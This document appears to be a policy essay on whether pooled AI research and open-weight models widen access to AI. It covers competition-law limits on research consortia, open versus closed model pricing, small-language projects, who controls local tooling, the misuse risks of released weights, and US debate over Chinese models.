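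The EU exemption also requires that all members have full access to the final results as soon as these are available. A consortium might not meet this condition if it gives weaker models or later access to members who contribute less. Charging those members a higher fee would be safer, as long as the fee isn't high enough to keep them out.

Members lose the whole exemption if they agree on the prices each will charge, though they may set a common fee when they license the model jointly. They also lose it if they forbid each other to do research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the project ends. A consortium may therefore ask members not to train a competing model during the project, but not afterwards. If it trained one model after another without a break, it could be hard to tell when the project had ended.

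Dividing up experiments is much less risky than limiting them. Five labs can agree to each test a different method and share the results, a kind of coordination that Katz and Ordover see as a benefit of joint research. If the labs also agreed to test nothing else, they could be suppressing competition, and theory suggests they might have a motive to do so when spillovers are small.

The large AI companies recently requested an exemption from competition law so that they could agree to slow down AI development together. The Trump administration has called this "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the competition experts who answered a question about such agreements for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted clearer guidance. A consortium that trains an open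 model doesn't need this kind of exemption, but it could attract the same suspicion if its members also agreed to delay their own models.

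## Does pooled research widen access to AI?

Pooled research probably gives more people access to AI, but mostly indirectly. When labs share research, each spends less on development, so more of them can afford to release a capable model. If the weights are open, many companies can host the same model, and competition between them keeps the price down. Users can also adapt an open model to a language with few speakers or to a local problem that no large company would pay to solve.

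The best evidence is that hosts of open models compete and charge low prices. Labs' technical reports show that borrowed methods save computing, but nobody has counted the models that exist only because of those savings. There is also little evidence on who gains access as a result. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models. It cites the code-sharing site GitHub, which counted almost 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023. GitHub also saw a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which it linked only indirectly to open AI tools.

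### How big are the gaps in price and ability?

Open models cost much less than closed ones, but the size of the gap depends on the models compared. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied the models that developers used on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. They gave more weight to the most popular models, so their average price gap partly reflects what people chose to buy. Mozilla compared the list prices of leading open and closed models in September 2026.

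A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs more tokens to finish a job. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the cost of a whole run on a single task, in which the model writes rules that detect cyberattacks.

| Comparison | Result for the open model | Its price relative to the closed one |
|---|---|---|
| Average model in use, 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | About 90% of the closed score on hard science questions | 12% ($0.23 against $1.86 per million tokens) |
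| Best open model and closed leader, 2026 (Mozilla) | 3 points behind | 60% |
| Open model and Anthropic's Fable 5, 2026 (Mozilla) | 2 points behind | 30% |
| GLM-5.3-flash and Claude Opus 5 on the security task, 2026 | Slightly ahead (0.74 against 0.69) | 4% ($2 against $50 a run) |

The last result comes from a version of the test that let models take as many turns as they needed. Under the usual limit of 70 messages, the leading open and closed models did about equally well.

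A small average gap between open and closed models can hide large gaps on particular tasks. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work, which means it would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41 per cent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that open models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models made the fewest errors.

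### Do users overpay for closed models?

Nagle and Yue estimate that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models. For each week from June to August, they looked for closed models that cost more than an open model and did worse on a test. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75 per cent on science questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 per cent and cost $2, yet people used it far more.

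They then calculated what users would have paid if they had switched whenever a better and cheaper open model existed. The median saving across four tests and three ways of choosing the replacement was 70.6 per cent. Applying that percentage to an estimated market of $35.1 billion gives the $24.8 billion.

That figure is a poor measure of waste because it counts only price and test scores. According to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle accepts that switching can be expensive for companies that have built a lot of software around one model, but the estimate doesn't subtract that cost. Public tests may also miss much of what customers pay for. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert writes that many of the improvements in the best closed models don't seem to show up in these tests.

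Nagle has come across companies that mistakenly think an open model would expose their private data, when they could run it on their own servers. Other customers could save money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model, so the whole saving shouldn't be attributed to open models. The study also had to assume that the whole market behaves like OpenRouter's customers, who make up just under 1 per cent of it.

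Nagle and Yue also estimated that users of open models would spend $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if those models disappeared. The figure is low partly because open models accounted for just a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter. It probably understates what open models are worth, since closed companies might raise their prices without this competition. It also leaves out what labs learn from each other's open research. Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, but this second estimate does not make open models look especially valuable.

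The 2025 figures are already out of date. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Mozilla, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

### Why cheap models don't prove that pooling works

Nagle and Yue think competition between hosts explains most of the price gap. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the link was weak.

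Competition among hosts can make a model cheap even if its research was expensive. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on research for a model that will produce 100 trillion tokens, and serving the model costs $0.40 per million tokens. The research adds $1 per million tokens, so if the lab keeps the model closed, it has to charge $1.40 to break even. If the lab releases the weights, hosts that owe it nothing can charge about $0.40.

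Suppose pooling halves the research bill. The closed lab could break even at $0.90, but the hosts' price would stay at $0.40 because it never included research costs. Pooling would mainly help the lab afford to release the model. It can also lower the hosts' costs if the shared research makes models cheaper to run, as DeepSeek's sparse attention does.

Low prices may have causes other than shared research. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* mentions two: open labs may save money by training on closed models' outputs, and the Chinese government may subsidise its labs.

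Falling prices are also inconclusive evidence that pooled research widens access. Mozilla finds that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. An earlier edition of its report attributed much of this fall to open models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's, according to Business Standard (2026). But better chips and competition between closed companies would also have lowered prices.

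Lower prices may not bring in many new users. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. However, the study compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't measure how many people would start using a good model if its price fell.

### Small languages and local needs

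Open models and tools can help people commercial labs have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

These examples show what is possible, but not how often it happens or how much shared research contributed to the projects. A community may also want to use shared tools without giving its own data to everyone. The Māori project's licence, for example, keeps the recordings with the communities that made them.

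Europe's experience suggests that pooling can help small languages. Tan and colleagues report that separate groups used public supercomputers to train models for languages such as Finnish, Italian and Norwegian. The models handled their own languages well enough, but the groups had split the computing time so finely that none could build a leading model. European developers increasingly train one model for many languages instead, which lets them share most of the cost. However, each language gets only part of the model's training, and BLOOM's developers found that a multilingual model did worse in English.

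### Who can afford to use free weights?

Tan and colleagues argue that open source alone won't make access to AI democratic. Downloaded weights are useless until somebody provides chips to run them, engineers to adapt them and money for upkeep. They therefore want governments to fund running and adapting models as well as training them.

Developers' complaints support this argument, because cheaper research would do little about most of the problems they report with open models. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 27 per cent cited high infrastructure or computing costs, 26 per cent cited security, privacy or compliance, and 24 per cent cited maintenance. Only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough. Open models were also less likely than closed ones to get from testing into a finished product.

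Lambert thinks open models almost always cost more for companies that want to use AI without developing anything themselves. Closed companies can charge less for a ready-made service because they spread its cost over many customers. This is consistent with the price figures because they cover only tokens, which are one part of a working product.

A firm that rents eight chips at $2 an hour each to run its own copy of an open model pays about $11,700 a month, even when the chips are idle. At Nagle and Yue's average prices, a firm that needs a billion tokens a month could buy them from a closed company for $1,860 or from a host of open models for $230. Running its own copy would be by far the most expensive choice. Using the host instead of the closed company would save $1,630 a month, which wouldn't pay for an engineer if the open model needed one. A firm that uses 50 billion tokens a month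 could save over $80,000 a month, so it has much more reason to take on the extra engineering work.

### Who controls the free tools?

People can avoid hosts by running small models on their own computers, often with llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues think this gives users more independence but moves power to the companies that maintain the software. Hugging Face hired llama.cpp's core team in February 2026. llama.cpp kept its open licence, and its maintainers got the steady support that their own small company had struggled to provide. But Hugging Face also runs the main site for finding open models, and llama.cpp can download models directly from that site.

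Nvidia has gained influence over another part of llama.cpp, the code that supports Vulkan. Vulkan is a standard that lets software use graphics chips from different manufacturers. Nvidia's engineers wrote almost none of this code until late 2024, but they made about half of the changes to it by 2026. One of their additions uses a feature that works only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor soon asked whether a version for other chips could follow.

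Companies that release models leave others to do most of the work of making them run. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 model families and found that the median owner had contributed nothing to llama.cpp's support for its own models. They suggest requiring developers of large open models to provide tested code for at least one kind of chip other than Nvidia's. Such a rule would help users but make each release more expensive.

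Lee and colleagues conclude that running models locally "raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising its ceiling". That seems right, although Hugging Face has much less control over llama.cpp than OpenAI has over ChatGPT. Users could fork the program if Hugging Face treated them badly, but they would have to find new maintainers because the core team now works for Hugging Face.

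### Nobody can recall released weights

Open weights also give access to people who want to do harm. Even Nvidia and the other companies that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open models accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. A developer of closed models can block a criminal's account or fix a dangerous fault for all its users, while an open developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

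The danger grows as open models improve. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes an open model from Z.ai that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. An American AI developer judged it about as good at this as Mythos Preview, a closed model that its maker had, five months earlier, considered too dangerous for general release. The committees' chairmen say anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October.

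Sharing research makes strong open models cheaper to build, so it probably adds to this risk. But a published training method helps a criminal much less than finished weights do, because few criminals can pay for a large training run. A group of labs could therefore share its methods while it tests the model, and decide later whether to release the weights.

The industry letter replies that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find weaknesses and practise responding to attacks. It adds that outside researchers can examine open models, while a closed model can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. On the security task, a cheap open model did as well as the best closed ones at writing rules to detect attacks, which gives this argument some support.

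Open models may not help defenders more than attackers. Attackers can use new weights the day they come out, while a hospital or a small bank may need months to repair its systems. A closed company could also give selected defenders access without publishing anything, though it might overlook small organisations. A consortium could give defenders a head start by letting them use its model for a few months before release, but everyone else would have to wait.

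Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, servers or hosting, so they would make money from open models. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed; they are non-profits, but promoting open software is a large part of their work. Closed labs also have an interest, since they would gain from limits on open models, and the warning about Z.ai's model came from an American developer that may compete with it. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found Z.ai's model to be the most capable open model yet for cyber work.

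### National interest

Governments may also fund or restrict open models to keep their companies from depending on a foreign rival. The chairmen of two House committees, both Republicans, spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the chairmen also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. They concluded that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

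US companies have found Chinese AI models useful. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the developers nothing. Anysphere built a programming model for its Cursor software on one of Moonshot's models, but this became public only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

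The chairmen compare these models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash said it would need six months to replace one model but could drop most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. A Chinese lab can't switch off weights that an American company has already downloaded. But the companies still depend on Chinese labs for better versions, which may come with stricter licences. The chairmen also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

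Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want an American programme to build open models and want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they also asked President Trump to give American open developers access to federal computing and to have government agencies use those developers' products. The administration was considering a milder rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

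Federal computing could widen access by helping American labs release more models. A ban would narrow it, at least until companies had an alternative that was as cheap and as good. Nagle also sees a diplomatic reason to fund American models, since countries with little money will probably choose open models, and the United States may lose influence if those all come from China.

A political split could also make research more expensive by stopping Chinese and American labs from learning from each other. In the earlier example, where half of development work is the same at every lab, ten labs that pool it pay 64 each. If they split into two groups of five, each lab pays 68, only about 6 per cent more. A country with just two open labs would lose more, because each would pay 80. The chairmen's proposals mostly concern the use of Chinese models, so American labs could still read Chinese papers.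 But the chairmen also say that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Chinese labs might publish less about how they built those models.
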